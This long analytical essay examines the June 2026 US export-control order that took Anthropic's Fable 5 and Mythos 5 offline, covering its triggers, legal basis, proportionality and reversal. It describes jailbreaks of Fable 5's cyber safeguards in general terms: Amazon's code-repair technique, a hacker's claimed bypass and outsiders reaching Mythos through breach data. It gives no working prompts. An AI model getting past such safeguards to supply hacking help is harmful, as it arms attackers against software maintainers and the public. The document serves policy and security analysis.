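Herrera and Nolan's sources describe Jassy's part as almost accidental. His call with the White House was already scheduled and was about something else. When he brought up the jailbreak, officials suggested telling Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy did so the same day, and also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

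Politico published a different account of how the contact began. It quoted someone familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model (as cited in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*). Amazon's only public statement was that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The statement fits Politico's account a little better, but officials could also have asked for more after Jassy first mentioned the problem.

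Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, planned to invest up to $20 billion more, and was selling Fable 5 to its own customers, so it is less likely to have invented or exaggerated a problem to hurt Anthropic. Amazon may have raised the matter without expecting an order that would take the models offline, though Herrera and Nolan found it unclear what Jassy had expected.

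The calls from other companies are harder to assess. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Arab News, reports that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns. If any of the others had found a separate weakness, officials had more technical evidence than Amazon's report. But the other leaders may equally have been repeating general worries about Mythos. On 12 June, Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

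On Friday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, among others. According to Politico's account of the calls, as summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, but officials felt that Amazon's findings were "proof" of a national security problem. During one call, Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump approved the restrictions soon after officials decided on them.

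In his letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before giving access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any user abroad or any foreign national anywhere. He warned of civil and criminal penalties. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Some of its employees were also foreign nationals. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans who were still allowed to use them. Its other models stayed online.

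### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The administration's fullest public account came from David Sacks, who by then co-chaired a council that advises the president on science and technology. Sacks wrote on X on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls because Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post. There, Sacks introduces the account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it was at least partly second-hand.

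Other officials were harsher, and one blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A person familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic's position "at the outset" was that the issue was not real and that the company would do nothing about it (Axios, 2026, *They screwed us*).

Anthropic disputed this. A person close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. People on Anthropic's side also said the 1 pm call was the first time the government had described Fable 5 as a national security threat, and that the caller gave no details. In its public statement, Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics either, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

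The two sides' accounts of Friday morning are hard to reconcile. If officials spent hours before 1 pm asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, the company had much more than 90 minutes' warning. The morning calls might have covered the jailbreak without mentioning national security or export controls. Or some of the hours that officials remembered might have come after the ultimatum, since the letter arrived almost three hours after the 90 minutes ended at 2:30 pm.

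Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked details is fair, because a company needs to know what a government wants fixed. But Anthropic did have some information about the finding. Amazon had already notified it, and by Friday night Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order and had checked the results against other models.

Both sides agree that Amodei disputed the finding's importance and that Fable 5 was still online when the letter arrived. An official who wanted the model down that afternoon could call this a refusal, while Anthropic could believe it was still discussing a fix. A lasting fix was not possible in 90 minutes, and Anthropic trained a new classifier over the following two weeks. A cruder filter might have been quicker but would have blocked even more ordinary programming. In practice, the company had to choose that afternoon whether to withdraw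 the model while it worked on the problem.

Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June, although the order's early-access scheme was voluntary and not yet in place. Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Another person close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and they had not objected. Their silence would not show that they had considered the safeguards good enough, but it does weaken the charge that Anthropic released the model without their knowledge.

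The Commerce Department later played down Amazon's role. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns before the letter. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

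The order came only about a day after Jassy's call, so the government had little time to evaluate Amazon's technique. It could have relied on earlier work, since Anthropic says that US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. But then officials would have known about the model's risks when it went on sale, and the testing alone wouldn't explain why they acted three days later. Amazon's report is the most likely trigger, even if it was only part of the reason.

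### Other possible causes

Another jailbreak was reported that week. Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions and posted screenshots of answers on several sensitive subjects, including hacking and chemistry. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic also said that the hacker had got the model to stop refusing but had not bypassed the separate classifiers.

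Little connects these posts to the order. Sacks attributed the jailbreak that prompted it to a trusted partner, whereas the posts came from an anonymous hacker. The posts may have made officials more willing to believe that the safeguards were weak, but no official cited them in the main accounts of the decision.

Concern about China may better explain the order. On 13 June the news site Semafor reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The claim came from one unnamed person, and Semafor could not establish which group was involved, how it had got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

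Some later coverage, including Nolan's article in Fortune, said the group had used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. Albergotti reported only that the group had access to Mythos. The difference matters because a hostile group's use of the jailbreak would have been evidence of misuse, and the public record contains no such evidence.

A Washington Post report on 15 June offered a possible explanation for the China claim. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations it wanted to add to Project Glasswing, and the administration had approved them. The company then told officials that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China.

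Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggested that this company was the mysterious group in Semafor's story. If so, Anthropic had granted the group access, and there was no break-in. Gizmodo also noted that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. His ownership is relevant because the Post's story relied on anonymous sources and made Amazon's report look less decisive, but it is not evidence that the story was wrong.

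Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the carrier earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there. The suspicion was mainly about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large interests in China. SK Telecom denied having ties to China. Anthropic cut off the carrier's access when the White House asked, days before the June order.

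The White House told Axios that the government was already threatening export controls at that point, but Wired and a person close to Anthropic said that it was not. The Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, summarises the Post as saying that the administration had considered such controls over the access list.

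The scope of the order fits this account. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is a reason to restrict Fable 5, but Mythos 5 already lacked the hacking safeguards, so its users did not need a jailbreak. Including Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials were also worried about which foreign organisations Anthropic was giving access to. A simpler explanation is that officials may have seen the two products as one model and written the order to cover both. The Post's account and the Amazon account are also compatible, since an agency that had wanted controls for weeks would have found it easier to get them once a trusted company reported a jailbreak.

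Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Sacks and a White House official denied that this dispute influenced the June order, but Herrera and Nolan describe it as part of the background because it had deepened hostility towards the company among Trump's technology advisers.

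## The legal basis of the June order

Congress had not passed a law for taking unsafe AI models off the market, so the Commerce Department used export law, which it had used for years to limit sales of advanced chips to China. This was the first known use of that law to restrict access to a particular AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

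### What the letter required

Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also applied to moving either model between two foreign countries or within one.

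Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A French engineer in California with a green card was therefore not a foreign person, although Anthropic's announcement referred to "any foreign national". The letter's wording would have required Anthropic to get a licence even to serve an American customer in Paris, because the destination was abroad.

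The requirement would last until the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sent another letter changing or cancelling it. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes how Anthropic could apply for a licence through the bureau's online portal. But one of the regulations Lutnick cited requires officials to presume against granting such licences.

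The criminal penalties that Lutnick threatened require a wilful violation, but the department can impose some civil penalties on a company that did not mean to break the rules. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit upheld this approach for companies that help others violate export controls. FedEx had paid $500,000 to settle 53 alleged violations. The department had faulted FedEx's screening software for flagging recipients only when their names exactly matched those on a government list.

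### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans at home. The shutdown followed from the way the rule applied to an online service:

1. **Officials treated use of a model as an export.** A customer in Toronto who sent Fable 5 a question would count as receiving an export, even though the model stayed on its servers.
2. **The deemed-export rule extended this to people inside the United States.** Answering a Canadian's question in California would count as an export to Canada.
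3. **Anthropic's own staff included foreign persons.** The company needed licences for some of its employees, potentially including people who would have worked on a fix.
4. **Anthropic could not identify the foreign customers.** An email address or payment card does not establish citizenship.
5. **Business accounts hid the people behind them.** An American bank might connect Fable 5 to an internal tool that thousands of employees use. Anthropic would see requests from the bank, but not the nationality of the person who typed each one.

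An imperfect check would still have left Anthropic at risk of violating the order. If a million foreign persons tried to use the models and a check stopped 99.9% of them, 1,000 would still get through, and each case could be a violation. Because the order was already in force, switching the models off was the only safe way to comply that evening.

The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). That could make a narrower shutdown possible next time, but users would have to share more personal information.

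### The two powers Lutnick cited

The first was section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, which is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It concerns those technologies that are essential to national security. Under subsection (a), the President leads several agencies in identifying them, through a process that must include a period for public comment. The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on the identified technologies under subsection (b). The Secretary can start with interim controls, including by telling a single company that it needs a licence.

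The second was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces under the act. The section, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or organisation. It applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries.

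Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence use worried him. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, called the citation odd because the regulation concerns a defined set of countries while the order applied worldwide. The regulation also defines military-intelligence use narrowly, covering work such as developing, operating or repairing items on the US Munitions List, so a hacking campaign may not qualify.

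The regulation also covers military-intelligence users, such as Russia's GRU, which makes the narrow definition less of a problem. Officials could rely on the risk that the GRU would get access to the model, however it then used it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for this concern, but finds no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person.

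The government could reply that intelligence services use front companies and borrowed accounts in friendly countries, so a ban limited to Russia and China would be easy to evade. This is a good reason to vet customers everywhere, but a much weaker one to require a licence for every Canadian.

### "Is informed" letters and public rules

An "is informed" letter, unlike the bureau's other main tools, creates a duty for a company by informing it that certain exports need a licence.

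| Tool | Who must comply | What brings an export under control |
|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | The company that receives it | A risk that officials have identified |
| Commerce Control List | Anyone exporting a listed item | The item's technical characteristics |
| Published rule on end uses | Anyone exporting an item that US export rules cover | What the exporter knows about the user and purpose |

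Officials publish the list and the rules, but letters are private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the bureau has regularly used letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. In 2025 the bureau sent letters to Nvidia about exports to China.

A letter suits an emergency because it can take effect the same day, without alerting attackers to a weakness that still needs fixing. But other developers cannot tell what would cause them to receive a similar letter. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule had put some model weights on the Commerce Control List, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could use a temporary category on the list to publish technical criteria that apply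 to every developer.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that ordinary use of Fable 5 releases neither. A user types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, source code or design. The bureau itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

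The bureau's earlier advisory opinions on cloud computing point to the same conclusion. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

The government would probably point to distillation, which means training one model on a large number of another's answers. If distillation can reproduce some of Fable 5's abilities, access to the model may transfer the technology. The essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Skilled people can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The comparison is imperfect because US agencies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models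 on a large scale. But distillation takes a great many answers, so it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on one engineer asking one question.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offered the government a better argument. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, the answer might be an export. This argument avoids the dispute over release because the user receives the answer.

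But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Most answers would not help anyone build such an item, and some security work would fall under the exemptions for vulnerability disclosure that followed the Wassenaar dispute. Rozenshtein therefore thought the government would have to defend a total ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the safeguards were too weak.

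The government's legal case is strongest for Anthropic employees who can handle the weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release. Enforcing the rule for these employees could also keep some researchers from repairing the safeguards.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exemption for widely disseminated software. This is hard to reconcile with its main argument, because if customers never receive the model, Anthropic has arguably not disseminated it to them.

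### Whether a letter could impose the control

Section 4817 expressly allows the Secretary to set an interim control by informing one company, so using a letter was permissible. It is less clear whether anyone had first identified these models, or a class of technology that includes them, under subsection (a). No such identification appears in the published accounts of the letter.

At the House hearing in July, Kessler, the bureau's head, said that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He said that "is informed" letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global reported. That may be true in general, but it does not explain how the department met the separate requirements of section 4817.

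The statute permits interim controls only on technology already identified under subsection (a). The government could argue that an interim control is meant to fill the gap before the full process finishes, but this wording counts against that argument. Even if an objection based on the wording succeeded, it would remove only one of Lutnick's two grounds, because the military-intelligence regulation has no comparable identification stage.

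An exception in section 4817 could also matter, because it bars controls on technology described in section 1702(b), a part of US sanctions law that protects "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay treats this protection as a limit that export regulations lack, but section 4817, which Lutnick cited, includes it. It is an open question whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

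### The executive order's promise of no licensing

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complained that the administration had disclaimed mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409, then used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". This is a weak legal objection because the executive order did not change agencies' existing powers.

The objection is stronger as a complaint about policy. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. HSF Kramer reasonably doubted that the process was still voluntary. A developer can decline to take part, but it now has to consider that it might get a letter after launch.

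### The government's position in court

The government's reading of "export" is debatable, but a court would probably have been reluctant to overturn the order. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls exempts the department's work from most of the ordinary law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. A challenger can still argue that officials acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their legal powers, but in the FedEx case the court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

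The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard such a claim is to win. The department had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over forced labour. The company objected that the relevant section mentioned weapons, terrorism and similar threats but not human rights. It still lost its bid for an injunction, because another clause lets the Secretary take "any other action" needed to carry out the act, unless the law prohibits it. The court also gave officials extra deference on national security and foreign policy.

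Much of the case against the June order would face the same obstacles. The bureau's own regulations and statements define "release" in detail, and the court doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support an *ultra vires* claim. Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill passed by the House in January 2026 that would let the bureau control remote access, as a sign that the bureau lacked this power. But the textile company had also relied on a pending bill, and the court gave that bill no weight.

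Courts have since become less willing to defer to agencies' readings of the law, and Moloney (2025) warned that this could weaken the bureau's national security powers. The change may help challengers less here. Even in 2022, the D.C. Circuit required them to show that an agency had violated a "clear and mandatory" limit, a harder test than the one it applied to ordinary agency decisions.

A challenger's best argument would therefore rely on limits in the act itself, such as the requirement in section 4817 to identify a technology first, with public comment, rather than on the bureau's old opinions on cloud computing. A challenger could also bring a constitutional claim. In August 2026 Anthropic won a permanent injunction against one of the Pentagon's two supply chain designations, partly on First and Fifth Amendment grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government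 and Anthropic* (2026). It lost its challenge to the other in September. Neither decision concerned export controls.

### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the technical tests behind it and the names of those who took part. The members also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether the department had followed the identification process in section 4817, and what criteria it would use to lift the requirement.

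They requested answers by 26 June, but the department does not appear to have published any. Kessler addressed the interagency question in testimony in July but gave no details of the technical assessment. At that hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

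The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion's development team included Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that it went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that the models were protected informational materials.

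Legion also argued that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. This argument is weaker, because the military-intelligence regulation applies to any item that falls under the export rules, even one without its own entry on the control list. Legion would need to show that remote access falls outside those rules altogether.

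Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left little for a court to block. He cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That evaluation is a judgement about danger, and citing it did not give up the claimed power to control access. In October the Congressional Research Service still described AI safety and security legislation as something Congress might consider.

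### What a finding must show

The regulation sets no standard of proof for a jailbreak report. To add a company to the Entity List, officials need reasonable cause based on "specific and articulable facts". To send a letter under section 744.22(b), they need only conclude that there is an unacceptable risk, a term the regulation does not define. A report need not show that the technique works reliably, gives attackers a new capability or has been used in a real attack.

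A well-founded decision would still need evidence for four claims: that the technique gets past the safeguards, that it provides hacking help not already available, that a military-intelligence service in one of the listed countries is likely to obtain that help, and that a licence requirement would make it harder to obtain. Amazon's report, as others have described it, supports the first claim. Anthropic's comparison with other models counts against the second, at least for the tasks in the report. The suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos might support the third, but officials have not published their evidence.

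Export law also limits what officials can do about a jailbreak, because a prompt that works for a foreign user also works for an American one. If Anthropic had been able to separate the two groups, an American criminal could still have used Fable 5 without a licence.

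## June 2026: was the response proportionate, and what ended it

Even if the June order was lawful, it could still have been a poor response to Amazon's report. It was proportionate only if it prevented more harm than it caused and no milder measure would have worked about as well. Officials and their critics disagreed on both points, partly because they disagreed about what Amazon had found.

### The case for acting

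Anthropic's release plan relied on Fable 5's safeguards because nothing else kept the public from using Mythos 5's exceptional hacking abilities, as Uren notes in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026), Sacks accuses the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

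This argument is strongest if the bypass gave access to the model's full abilities. Administration officials told Fox Business that it did. By Lawrence's account, they said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked all the hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who have read Amazon's report, describe something much smaller. Lawrence's article gives no example of an attack that needed Mythos-level skill.

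Even a small bypass could be a warning, because Amazon's researchers needed only two days and a team with more time might find something worse. The blogger thezvi opposed the order but acknowledges this argument in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, comparing the bypass to a bear that has escaped from its cage, even though it has done only the trivial damage of eating two flowers.

Anthropic replies that the technique reached only the safety margin, not anything dangerous. This view is supported by the bounty hunters' failure to find a universal jailbreak. However, UK AISI quickly made progress towards one, which supports the officials' view.

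Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. A hostile intelligence service would keep its method secret, so the lack of known attacks was only mildly reassuring. Access restrictions had also failed in April, when outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model, Tom's Hardware reports.

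Anthropic kept 30 days of traffic and could search it for earlier uses of the technique. But a request to fix code resembles a huge number of ordinary requests, so an attacker who used the technique quietly might have been hard to find.

Finally, some of the harm from waiting would have been permanent. Repairing the classifier in July would not let Anthropic take back an exploit that somebody had obtained in June, or the files stolen with it, whereas the government could reverse a shutdown with a letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons, though he did so on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls.

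According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Sacks had set a different condition, that Anthropic fix the jailbreak, and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court". If the government mainly needed time to protect its own networks, no new classifier could have been enough. Delay can also do permanent harm, because an attacker may use a flaw that defenders failed to find during a shutdown.

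### The case against the order

On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and other security professionals published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. Two days later the letter had nearly 150 signatories, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Not all of them wanted AI regulation, but they agreed that any rules should be based on scientific evaluations, come from a democratic process and give companies time to fix problems.

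Their main technical claim was that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Like Anthropic, they said that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could reproduce the behaviour in Amazon's report. Few of the signatories can have read the report, and in the letter they call their account of the research "our understanding", but Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute.

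The claim was only partly right, because Epoch AI had measured a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws. The weaker models' success also did not show what else the technique could have made Fable 5 do.

thezvi proposed an experiment to find out. Testers would take valuable, unpatched software in which Mythos had built an exploit that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. They would then try to exploit it using Fable 5 and the reported technique, without knowing in advance where the flaw was, and compare their results with those of people using the two weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better, the technique offered no useful capability gain. CAISI already tested models' hacking ability, so it could probably have run a small version within days.

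Moussouris, who did not consider the technique a bypass, called this kind of repair work "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security" in a blog post that CyberScoop quotes. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, raises the objection that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. An attacker could compare the repaired code with the original to locate the flaw.

thezvi replied that this leaves the attacker to work out the weakness and build the exploit, which is the work that makes Mythos dangerous. That is a good reply for most of what Amazon found, but a weaker one for the single case in which Fable 5 also produced exploit code. The technique also needs the target's source code, so it is of most use against open-source programs. Those programs run much of the internet, but defenders can check them in the same way.

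AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* adds that the shutdown hurt the people who maintain this software. The group runs public events for testing AI safeguards and helped draft the open letter. It points out that many open-source developers are not US citizens, and says they increasingly rely on AI coding agents because attackers are exploiting newly reported flaws faster. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not".

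This argument conflicts somewhat with the claim about weaker models. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were nearly as useful, defenders could have used them for a few weeks without losing much. The critics can avoid the problem by treating the two products separately. Fable 5 blocked so much security work at launch that, according to the letter, it became a joke among security staff, so many of them lost little when it disappeared. The Project Glasswing members who lost Mythos 5 lost more, because it was a much better tool.

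Anthropic's broadest objection was that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". AI Village agreed that no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance to jailbreaks. But *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a government official described a narrower standard. The official said that other models on the market posed less risk because they did not exceed the level Mythos had reached, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release.

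A threshold of this kind answers the charge that officials would have to ban everything. It also explains why they could tolerate a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 but not a narrow one of a stronger model. However, the government had not published one. AI Village's point that every safeguard eventually fails can also support the officials, since a government might conclude from it that the public should not be allowed to use the most dangerous models at all, however well their makers protect them.

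The order could also discourage people from reporting weaknesses. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that the order might make AI companies less open with the government. Amazon's private report had helped remove a product that Amazon itself sold. Another company with a similar finding might now tell only the developer, or nobody. The shutdown also made politicians abroad worry about their countries' dependence on American AI. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5.

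### Disagreements about fact and about risk

The largest factual dispute is whether the technique gave access to abilities that weaker models lacked, and a test like thezvi's could settle it. Officials could settle another by publishing evidence about whether a hostile service had used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. People who agreed on both answers might still disagree about the order.

Suppose switching the models off for two weeks costs their users $400 million, and a major cyberattack would cost $20 billion. The shutdown is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than two percentage points. These numbers are invented, and nobody had good estimates of the real ones in June. An official who fears the collapse of a payment system would estimate far greater damage and accept a much smaller reduction in risk. A security manager who relied on Mythos 5 might expect the shutdown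 to raise the chance of an attack.

Many critics accepted that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on advanced models might sometimes be justified but needed clear rules and consistent standards. Transformer took a similar view and called the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. Anthropic had also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. The objection to the lack of a formal process is strong even if the danger was real, since such a process might have produced the missing measurements.

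Anthropic could have done more to avoid the order. thezvi thought the officials' reasoning was nonsense, but that the company should have taken Fable 5 down while it tried to change their minds. Uren similarly advised companies to agree if the administration asks them to reassess their safeguards. A voluntary pause of Fable 5 would have left Mythos 5 with the defenders already using it.

The government also knowingly chose a broad measure. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick on the evening of 12 June that the company would be unable to keep the model available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal account that thezvi quotes.

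On the evidence made public, a pause of several days for Fable 5 would have been reasonable while CAISI tested the technique on hard tasks. Including Mythos 5 is much harder to justify as a response to the jailbreak, since its users did not need a jailbreak. The suspicions about Chinese access might justify it, but they called for a review of who had access, which officials could have done without cutting off every approved American organisation.

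### The talks and the partial return of Mythos 5

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington the weekend after the order. Cairncross joined a working meeting at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, according to a Reuters report carried by teiss, and the company's staff spoke to officials almost every day.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were bad at first. Kahn reports that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to show her the report may have made them worse. Her politics have no bearing on whether she described the report correctly, but showing it to her did not help Anthropic persuade these officials.

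Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, helped lead the later talks and met Lutnick. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg, whose article Fortune (2026) carried, that Amodei stayed in the background and that this reduced friction. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns.

Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies, but the United States refused. Thezvi quotes an administration official who called exempting even a close ally "completely illogical". The refusal made some sense if the danger was a jailbreak that anyone could use, but it left UK AISI without access.

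Lutnick then relaxed the order in two letters.

| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for all foreign destinations and foreign persons | Same requirement |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees |
| 30 June | Requirement lifted | Requirement lifted |

The list in the 26 June letter contained more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter let Lutnick change the list at any time. He cited "significant progress" in the talks and wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the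 concerns.

Mythos 5 therefore returned first, although it had fewer safeguards against hacking. This was sensible, since an organisation that the government trusts with Mythos 5 has no reason to jailbreak a model with more safeguards. But the same was true on 12 June, and exempting approved organisations in the original letter would have spared many of them two weeks without Mythos 5.

On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the process the company thought best. Officials were now being cautious with more than one developer, which weakens the suspicion that they only wanted to punish Anthropic. It also gives some support to critics who had expected the June order to slow other releases.

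### Anthropic's commitments

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day after 19 days offline. In his letter, he cited three commitments by Anthropic as the reason: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity.

Anthropic described its plans in more detail:

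- **Early access:** The government will get models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic staff will help officials test both.
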